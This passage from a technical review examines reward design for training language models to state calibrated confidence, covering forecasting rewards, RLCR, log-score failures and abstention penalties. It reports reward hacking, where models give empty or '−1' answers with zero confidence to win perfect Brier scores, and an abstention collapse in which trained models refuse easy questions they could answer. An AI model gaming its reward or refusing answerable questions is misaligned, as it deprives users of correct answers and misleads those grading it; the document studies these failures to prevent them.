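Igoe and colleagues then trained each classifier on two of the three domains and tested it on the third. They measured how much of the improvement from full training remained, where 0% matches untrained Qwen3 and 100% matches the classifier trained on all three domains.

| Domain left out of training | Brier score there | Reliability gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
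|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependency | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

In an unfamiliar domain, the models kept most of their gains in calibration but almost none of their gains in resolution. Only the classifier tested on gene dependency beat a constant forecast of 50%. On genetic variants, resolution was lower than before training.

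The calibration result is weaker than it looks because all three domains have the same artificial base rate of 50%. A model that learns to centre its forecasts on 50% in two domains will be better calibrated in the third for that reason alone. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may account for the transfer. A better test would use domains with different base rates, such as 10%, 50% and 80%. The original test also covered only classifiers, so models trained with reinforcement learning might transfer differently.

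It isn't surprising that discrimination didn't transfer, because much of it depends on facts about one domain. For genetic variants, the fully trained classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence, and seeing all 16 results raised this by only 5 points. The researchers attribute the high starting probability to the fact that neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Training on some variants could therefore help the classifier predict others in the test, but not how a drug affects a cancer cell.

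### Win rates instead of outcomes

All these experiments rewarded forecasts against single outcomes, and their models improved. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that this approach failed for American football. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, mid-game, a team's chance of winning. The game results were too noisy a target, and the training updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

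One possible reason for the different result is that all the plays in a game lead up to the same final score. Thousands of plays may therefore contain far fewer independent outcomes than thousands of news questions.

Singh and colleagues replaced the outcome with an empirical win rate, the share of past cases in a similar state of play that ended in a win. They also kept the updates from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by applying updates only to the forecast. With this reward, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

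Scoring forecasts against a win rate instead of single outcomes removes most of the noise. In the earlier example, a correct forecast of 20% needed 256 single outcomes to clearly outscore a base rate of 30%. If the target is an exact win rate of 20%, the correct forecast scores 0.01 better every time, so one game is enough to show the difference.

But the win rate is itself a base rate for a narrower group of cases, which can limit what the model learns. Suppose teams in a certain situation win 50% of the time, but this team's quarterback has just been injured and its true chance is 35%. If the reward uses the outcome, saying 35% scores better than saying 50% by 0.15² = 0.0225 on average. If it uses the win rate for the situation, 35% scores worse by the same amount, so the model would do best to ignore the injury.

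If *t* is the win rate for the state and *p* is the model's forecast, the reward −(*p* − *t*)² is highest at *p* = *t*, whatever other information the model has. A model trained perfectly on this reward reproduces the table of win rates and can't do better than the table except by accident. The information lost is the table's grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases in the same state.

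The football results are consistent with this limit but don't show that it held the model back. The trained model had the same Brier score as a simple table-based estimator, as expected under the limit, but so did an untrained frontier model that no win-rate reward had limited. Singh and colleagues conclude that the market's small remaining advantage came from live information that none of the three had. Their model probably had little to gain from a different reward, because its inputs contained hardly anything beyond the state of play. The limit should start to matter in a test with injury reports in the prompt.

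Dividing the games into narrower states raises the limit but leaves fewer past cases for calculating each win rate, and Xu and colleagues warn that small samples bring noise back into the target. The method therefore suits football, which has many comparable situations, much better than one-off political events.

### Base-rate forecasts or extreme ones?

In their survey, Xu and colleagues claim that outcome-only rewards may, in some training setups, encourage base-rate forecasts. They suggest this happens because outcome rewards are rare and noisy, and don't show which of the model's steps helped. They cite no source for the claim. It follows a description of FutureWorld, a system where a model researches open questions and is rewarded once they resolve, but they don't say that FutureWorld's developers observed the problem.

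Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe a related concern, the "simple reward structure" problem. A model can earn rewards without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. If an event doesn't happen, for instance, a low forecast earns more reward than the model's higher ones, however poor the reasoning behind it, whereas in mathematics a bad argument seldom leads to the right answer.

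Poor reasoning can also produce extreme forecasts rather than ones near the base rate, as in the best-documented failure. When Turtel and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model generated reasoning that put the chance at "almost zero" and a forecast of 0.000.

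Without the division, only 7.9% of the forecasts were this extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became nonsense. The researchers then trained on the larger set of questions and added penalties for gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations. These changes reduced the nonsense, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which had the greater effect.

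A large share of extreme forecasts can be appropriate. The Polymarket questions included whether London's highest temperature on a given day would fall between 37 and 38°F, and a forecast under 10% is often right for such a narrow range. A 7.9% share of extreme forecasts could even be too low. The forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 are clearer evidence of overconfidence, because the model gave them even for events that were merely unlikely or when its reasoning included doubts.

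The Brier score barely penalizes a forecast of 0% when the true chance is 5%. The error adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss, so a small distortion in the training algorithm can outweigh it. The log score penalizes such forecasts much more severely, although trainers usually limit the penalty by treating 0% as 0.1%.

None of these experiments produced a model that answered every question with the base rate. Ranking and resolution improved wherever researchers measured them on questions like those in training. The results closest to the survey's claim are the low estimated skill on *Future-as-Label*'s generated questions and the biology classifiers' performance in unfamiliar domains. In both cases, the models seem to have learned roughly how high their probabilities should be, but much less about which events were more likely.

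## What happens when the model chooses an answer and states its confidence?

In the forecasting experiments, researchers fixed the event and the model supplied only a probability. On open-ended questions, the model also writes the answer it assigns a probability to, so it can give a throwaway answer.

### Scoring only the confidence

If the reward is only minus the Brier score of the stated confidence, the throwaway answer to the treaty question, "3000, confidence 0%", gets the maximum reward of zero. If the model instead gives an answer with a chance *p* of being correct and states *p* as its confidence, its average reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.16 when *p* is 80%. An answer with some chance of being correct therefore gets a lower average reward than the throwaway answer unless it is certain to be correct.

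Damani and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that got 63% of its answers right on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. When they trained it further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its Brier score and ECE were both zero, the best possible score, so a leaderboard based on either measure would have ranked it first.

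*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with a smaller model and mathematics problems. A version trained only on correctness solved 95% of the easy problems in one dataset. Versions trained only on the Brier score or the log score solved fewer than 0.1% of them.

### Paying for correct answers as well

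Damani and colleagues' solution is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds the ordinary reward for a correct answer. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A correct answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. A throwaway answer with 0% confidence earns zero.

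To see which answer the model should give, suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being correct. The first term is then worth *p* on average. The squared gap averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), by the same algebra as in Murphy's decomposition. Subtracting it gives

expected reward = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best confidence to state is therefore *q* = *p*, which earns the model *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If it assigns one date a 50% chance of being right and another a 30% chance, the first earns 0.25, the second earns 0.09 and "3000" earns nothing.

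This works only if the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. With a bonus of *b* instead of 1, an honest model earns *p*² + (*b* − 1)*p* on average. If *b* is 0.5, this is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so a throwaway answer, which earns 0, earns more on those questions. RLCR's bonus of 1 is the smallest for which a throwaway answer never earns more than an honest one.

Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. At any stated confidence *q*, the bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty that the scoring rule gives a correct answer compared with a wrong one. With the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is never more than 1.

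### Why the log score fails here

With the log score, the extra penalty is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as the confidence *q* approaches zero, so no finite bonus can offset it. With a bonus of 1, an honest model earns *p* − *H*(*p*) on average, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.69 when *p* is 50%.

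The table shows the average reward for an honest answer under RLCR, the log version, and a version that doubles the Brier penalty but keeps the bonus at 1. A throwaway answer earns zero under all three.

| Chance that the best answer is correct | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | −0.045 | −0.15 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
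| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a throwaway answer earns a higher reward than the best available answer whenever the best one is less than about 65% likely to be correct. Among answers with less than a 27% chance of being correct, the less likely ones earn more.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. For each question, a program assigned hidden probabilities to five options and drew options at random according to those probabilities. The model saw between zero and five draws and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence if it was really unsure. The best guess is rarely at least 65% likely to be right, so the log reward favours "−1" almost every time.

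After training on 10,000 such questions, the log-trained model nearly always answered "−1". Its accuracy was 0, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00. The model trained with RLCR's Brier version kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

Training can reinforce a throwaway answer only after the model has produced one, and the prompt in this game made the exploit easy to find by describing it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with the log version, it didn't collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They suggest that whether a model finds the exploit depends on the data and the model's size.

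Tan and colleagues later found the exploit in ordinary datasets, using a 3-billion-parameter model. One was a version of HotpotQA in which they had randomly removed two paragraphs per question, so some questions lacked the necessary facts.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
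| Log score with a bonus of 1 | 20% | 6% | 2% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This matches the algebra, because on hard questions the best answer's chance of being correct is more often below the break-even point of 50%. Testing mostly on easy questions could therefore miss much of the damage. The results also varied between datasets. With both faulty rewards, accuracy fell to nearly zero on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, but by only a few percentage points on another mathematics set. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when the exploit appears.

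The log score still works if its weight is low enough. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which gives likelier answers a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is above 1 in 203 (about 0.5%). The model's accuracy was then close to that of the version rewarded only for correctness. They suggest limiting stated confidences to values above that threshold to close the remaining gap.

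### When the best answer is a long shot

Under RLCR, the expected reward for an honest attempt is always at least as high as for a throwaway answer, but on hard questions it is only slightly higher. The slope of *p*² is 2*p*, which approaches zero as *p* does. Raising the chance of being correct from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0% to 5% adds only 0.0025.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ran into this problem while training OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers open-ended questions about future events. They used news articles to generate about 52,000 training questions, such as which US state would be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. The model gives a short answer and a probability, and a second language model checks whether the answer matches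 what happened. The questions are hard, and the finished model answered only about a third of those in the test set correctly.

They compared three rewards. The first rewarded only correct answers. The second, which they called "only Brier score", gave 1 − (*q* − 1)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Despite its name, this is exactly RLCR's reward, as they show in an appendix. The third added 1 to the second's reward for a correct answer, which raises the total bonus *b* to 2 and an honest model's expected reward to *p*² + *p*.

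The model trained with RLCR's reward answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding the extra bonus cut this to about 4%, and the model made low-confidence guesses instead. The model trained with the bonus was more accurate on the 207 validation questions, and its stated confidence scored at least as well. The model trained only on correctness was so overconfident that it would have scored better by stating 0% every time.

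A guess with probability *p* = 0.05 of being correct, stated with that confidence, earns 0.0025 on average under RLCR and 0.0525 with the extra bonus, 21 times as much. If the guess is correct, it earns 0.0975 under RLCR and 1.0975 with the bonus. Chandak and colleagues attribute the "Unknown" answers to the low reward for correct low-confidence guesses, which discourages the model from exploring possible answers.

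The extra bonus also increases the noise, so the signal improves less than 21-fold. The average gain over "Unknown" reaches two standard errors after about 304 questions under RLCR and about 83 with the extra bonus.

Overconfidence may help explain why a model would move towards "Unknown". A weak incentive to guess doesn't fully explain it, because the expected reward for a guess with accurate confidence is *p*², which is never below zero. When the model states confidence *q* and its true chance is *p*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², which equals *q*(2*p* − *q*) and is negative whenever *q* is more than twice *p*. A model that says 15% when its chance is 5% therefore earns −0.0075 on average and would do better to answer "Unknown". With the extra bonus, the same guess earns 0.0425 on average, and "Unknown" is the better answer only if the model states more than about 28%.

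Untrained models are often much more overconfident than this. Before training, Chandak and colleagues' model named South Korea with 85% confidence when asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. After 800 training steps with the extra bonus, it named China with 30% confidence. The correct answer was India, so the model was still wrong, but it had learned to guess more cautiously.

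Once a model has learned to answer "Unknown" to a certain type of question, that habit may be difficult to reverse. Chandak and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. If all eight are "Unknown, 0%", they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Eight independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being correct, would include at least one correct answer about a third of the time.

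An experiment by Tan and colleagues also suggests that a weak incentive when *p* is near zero can be harmful. One of their rewards gives an honest model about *p*²/2 when *p* is small, half as much as RLCR. In theory, this reward never makes a throwaway answer the better choice, but the model trained with it reached only 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for correctness alone. Accuracy fell little on the other datasets, so the DeepMath result may have another cause.

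The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so adding it doesn't weaken the incentive for honesty. A low-confidence guess is also more useful than "Unknown", since anyone who doesn't want unlikely answers can filter them out. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

### Does the confidence vary between questions?

Even a model that tries to answer every question can play safe by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence each time, which is equivalent to a climatology forecast. Under RLCR, the model then loses only the extra reward it could have earned by using the information it has about which of its answers are right, so we need to check whether trained models use it.

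Damani and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The test questions had both relevant paragraphs. The last column below compares each model's Brier score with *a*(1 − *a*), the score it would get if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy *a*.

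| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Skill against a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −59% |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B, RLCR | 61.3% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −1% |
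| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 61.8% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.23 | −19% |

The model trained only on correctness scored the same as one that always states 100% confidence. RLCR improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but always stating 62% would have scored about 0.235, so more than four fifths of the improvement required no information about individual questions. The remaining improvement, from 0.235 to 0.21, gives RLCR a skill of 11%, or between 9% and 13% allowing for rounding in the published scores.

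That skill is modest but probably real. RLCR's confidences covered the whole range from 0 to 1, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, and the accuracy at each level was close to the stated confidence. The model may also have learned more than this test showed, because none of the test questions had missing paragraphs, which would have given it an easy reason to lower its confidence.

RLCR improved the other two models' calibration compared with training on correctness alone, but neither did better than stating the same confidence for every answer. Qwen3-8B remained badly overconfident even on the type of question it had trained on.

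On mathematics, RLCR did not use all the available information. Its AUROC was 0.67, while a separate classifier that read another model's solutions reached 0.78. RLCR also reached 0.78 after a short warm-up on 500 examples of more specific reasoning about possible errors.

The correctness-only model states confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset. Its overconfidence did not show on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, because it answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

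### Why stated confidences cluster

Two studies from September 2026 find that confidences often cluster on a few values even after training with RLCR. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three models' answers to mathematics problems before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers had high confidences too.

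They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. During training, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, and the model stated few different confidence values for each question. It had mostly switched from one set of high confidence values to another. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The training method helps explain this. A language model states its confidence by sampling a number as text, and training changes the probability of each number only after the model has sampled it. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a number is proportional to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average.

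Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model states 90% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 30% the other time. Stating 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.57 for stating 90%, so the reward strongly favours 30%. But the push towards 30% is only about 0.0036, because the model almost never states it. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times stronger. With eight samples per question, about 92% of groups would contain no "30%". The push is still in the right direction, so longer training could overcome the problem.

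Shifting between confidence levels that the model already uses is much easier. If it usually says 95%, sometimes says 85%, and is right 80% of the time, it can greatly improve its calibration by choosing 85% over 95% more often on every question. It can do this without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that when a model samples its confidence number, the Brier reward also pushes it to settle on one number for each answer. If it gives 60% half the time and 80% half the time for the same answer, its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always gave 70%. The model could still give different numbers for different answers, but settling early would leave it with less variation to learn from.

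The evidence on how much information is lost is mixed. Although AUROC didn't rise during Wang and colleagues' training run, their finished RLCR model had an average AUROC of 0.82 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. On eight general benchmarks, it averaged 44% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.311. It would have had a better Brier score, at most 0.246, if it had given every answer on a benchmark the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that benchmark.

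The starting model may explain why Damani and colleagues found a wide range of confidences while Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues didn't. Damani and colleagues got their main results from a base model that hadn't been through this kind of training. The other two groups used Qwen3-8B, whose confidences are clustered at high values from the start. When Damani and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, its confidences also did poorly at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.58.

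### Training the confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) argue that accuracy and calibration can conflict when a model is overconfident. The model can lower its average confidence by choosing high-confidence answers less often. Those answers are usually right more often than the others, so accuracy falls. Damani and colleagues prove only that the best possible policy under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated, so an individual training step can still improve one while worsening the other.

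Studies have found different effects of RLCR on accuracy. Damani and colleagues found a loss of about 1 percentage point on HotpotQA compared with training on correctness alone. Fan and colleagues found losses of 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in programming. Wang and colleagues' RLCR model was slightly more accurate on mathematics than their correctness-only model.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, uses a correctness reward to train only the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward to train only the stated confidence. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. It also reduced the untrained model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

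DCPO scores each stated confidence against a mixture of whether that answer was correct and the share of sampled answers to the same question that were correct. This makes the target less noisy. However, Tan and colleagues note that DCPO's measure of error, the absolute difference from the target, isn't a proper score. Suppose half the answers to a question are correct and the mixture weights both parts equally. The target is then 75% for a correct answer and 25% for a wrong one, and a model minimises its expected error by stating 75% whether it is 60% or 90% sure of its answer. This could encourage stated confidences to cluster. In Fan and colleagues' programming tests, the model trained with DCPO gave half of its answers its highest stated confidence.

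Training confidence separately can also make it nearly constant. Damani and colleagues started with their correctness-only model and used a Brier reward to train only its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model's Brier score of 0.24 was slightly worse than it would have been if the model had always stated 62% confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that the earlier training may have left too little variety in the model's outputs, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation.

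Wang and colleagues therefore spread out the confidences before reinforcement learning starts. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If 30% of the answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 65% and the wrong ones 15%, so the average over all 50 answers is still 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value. From wrong answers, the model learns only the confidence, not the reasoning.

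Starting RLCR from this model raised average AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.86 and lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. On the general benchmarks, the Brier score improved from 0.311 to 0.232, though AUROC rose by only 0.02. Accuracy rose slightly on both sets. Without the reinforcement learning, CalibSFT improved calibration on the general benchmarks but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, meaning that the model's confidences distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well. The biology classifiers showed the same pattern in unfamiliar domains.

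### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

A model that prints "90%" may have given some probability to "70%" and "80%" as well. Fan and colleagues averaged over these possibilities instead of using the printed number. For a model trained only on correctness, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 without retraining. For RLCR, AUROC rose only from 0.83 to 0.85, and ECE hardly changed. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information about correctness that the printed number left out, but averaging over them did little to improve calibration.

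The CREDO method reserves two tokens to stand for high and low confidence. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, its confidence is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 75%. This number varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can calculate which way to adjust it without waiting for the model to produce a better one. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the answers, with more weight on those whose results differ most from the model's confidence.

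In mathematics, CREDO's confidences gave 372 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to trust, compared with 15 for RLCR. More thresholds don't necessarily mean more information, since random confidences would also give many, but CREDO's confidences also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Among the half of its mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were correct, compared with 95.2% for RLCR. In programming, the figures were 88.5% and 80.9%. CREDO was also more accurate overall, so better confidences explain only part of these differences.

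CREDO's training target still includes some hedging. Like DCPO's, it mixes an answer's own result with the share of correct answers to the same question. With equal weights and eight answers per question, a model that is 90% sure of an answer to a question it gets right 30% of the time should report about 64%. The question's success rate acts as a narrow base rate, like the win rates in the football experiment, and pulls the reported confidence towards it. Fan and colleagues also tried a target based only on the answer's own result. It gave a lower ECE in programming, but the mixed target gave better accuracy and Brier scores in both domains.

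## What happens when the model may decline to answer?

A stated confidence of 5% warns a reader in much the same way as "I don't know". During training, however, a model can adjust its stated confidence gradually, while it must either answer a question or decline it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because a refusal scores no higher than a mistake. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is therefore never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing made-up facts.

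This grading also discourages developers from fixing the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. The models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so the change would lower their scores on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

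The usual remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ.

Answering gains points on average when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer above that threshold and decline below it. The threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 82% when λ is 4.5. A model that is 70% sure therefore gains an average of 0.40 points by answering when λ is 1, but loses an average of 0.65 when λ is 4.5.

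Many exams for people have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. To get a threshold *t*, which they call a *confidence target*, the examiner sets λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) and tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. For a threshold of 75%, λ is 3. No single level of caution suits every penalty, so without a stated target the model has to guess how cautious to be.

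Telling models how their answers will be scored can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that when the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

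### What a refusal rate leaves out

Suppose a model has 1,000 questions to answer. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 500 easy ones and a 20% chance on each of 500 hard ones.

| Policy | Refusal rate | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0% | 550 | 450 | 55% | 100 | −1,475 |
| Decline half at random | 50% | 275 | 225 | 55% | 50 | −737.5 |
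| Decline the hard half | 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 400 | 225 |
| Decline everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Two of these policies have a refusal rate of 50%, but only one uses the model's knowledge to choose which questions to decline. The other declines at random, which halves the number of right answers as well as the number of errors, so accuracy on answered questions stays at 55%. A refusal rate therefore means little without that accuracy. Coverage matters too, because a model could reach high accuracy by answering only its easiest question.

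A more direct test is to make the model answer the questions it declined. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the model's accuracy on those questions to be below the threshold. This condition is too weak when the threshold is high. In the example, a model that declines everything would get 55% right if forced to answer. That is below the 82% threshold, so the model passes even though it should have answered half of the questions. The test has to measure accuracy on easy and hard questions separately.

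### How training can end in refusing everything

At λ = 4.5, the best policy in the table scores 1,700 points more than a policy that answers everything. A policy that declines everything gains 1,475 of those points without being able to tell easy questions from hard ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can gain these 1,475 points first and then stop improving.

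In their analysis, the model answers with probability *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* is a number that depends on the question and that training can raise or lower. The reward pushes *v* with a strength of

*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ].

The bracket is the expected score for answering, so the update goes in the right direction for each question. But the factor *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so a model that almost never answers gets almost no signal that answering would raise its expected score.

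Trainers might expect the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, to prevent this. If *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*, the penalty pulls with a strength of

β × *a*(1 − *a*) × (*v*₀ − *v*).

This contains the same factor, so the reward's push and the pull towards the original model vanish together.

The total KL penalty for never answering is also limited. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, the penalty is about 0.11 points per question. In the example, refusing everything raises such a model's score by about 1.3 points per question before the penalty. The KL divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as answers disappeared, so it would preserve a small share of answers, but trainers don't normally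 use it.

Training looks healthy to a developer who watches only the average reward, even as coverage collapses. The reward starts well below zero because the model makes many heavily penalized errors, and it rises as the model answers less. The push away from answering weakens as answers become rarer, so the reward levels off near zero, with the remaining loss shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time.

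Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this, and in the models they analyse, removing any one of them prevents the collapse.

- Answering everything must lose points on average, which happens when overall accuracy is below the threshold. In the example, 55% is below the threshold for λ = 4.5 but above the one for λ = 1.
- The questions must share a bounded readout, meaning that the same few parameters turn a limited internal signal into a decision on every question. Penalties on hard questions then also make the model decline easy ones. If each question had its own *v*, training would find the right threshold.
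- Declining must be a discrete action that the model samples during training.

The first condition may be common on difficult factual questions. When the benchmark AA-Omniscience launched in 2025 with a penalty of 1, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero.

Che and colleagues simulated a model with the same two kinds of question, 90% and 20%, and varied how well its internal signal distinguished them. The model initially answered about 88% of questions. They compared two methods. One trained the model to answer or decline, and the other trained it to report its confidence on every question and applied the 82% threshold only afterwards.

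| Quality of the signal | Best possible coverage | Trained to answer or decline | Trained to report a confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

With the strong signal, reporting a confidence earned 97% of the best possible score. With λ = 1, neither method collapsed, as the first condition predicts. The collapse can be temporary, because the model very slowly learns to separate the two kinds of question. With the medium signal, the model began answering again after about 33,000 units of training time, over three times the length of the main simulation. With the weak and strong signals, it still hadn't recovered after 10 million units.

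### The same collapse in language models

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on trivia questions with the 82% threshold. The model was originally right 15–35% of the time on four fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be either a symbol for answering or one for declining, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering.

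The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% right. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, they could show with 95% confidence that its accuracy stayed above the threshold throughout.

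Paired control runs removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the refusals on easy ones in the main runs. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control runs, the reward gradient was 108.

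A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version partly recovered. When it had the option to decline, this model already answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, so stopping at step 5,000 would have left a model that refused nearly everything. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, it began to answer again, and the median returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so many easy questions remained unanswered.

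These runs show that the collapse can happen in real language models, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers deliberately chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and they tested only one family of models, on short factual questions. They didn't test models that can decline in their own words at any point in an answer. Their proofs also don't fully cover an ordinary language model, in which the same parameters produce answers and refusals.

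### How GRPO can turn every penalty into 1

The live runs subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by its standard deviation, so GRPO's scaling didn't cause the collapse. The scaling can cause a different problem by erasing the penalty the designer chose.

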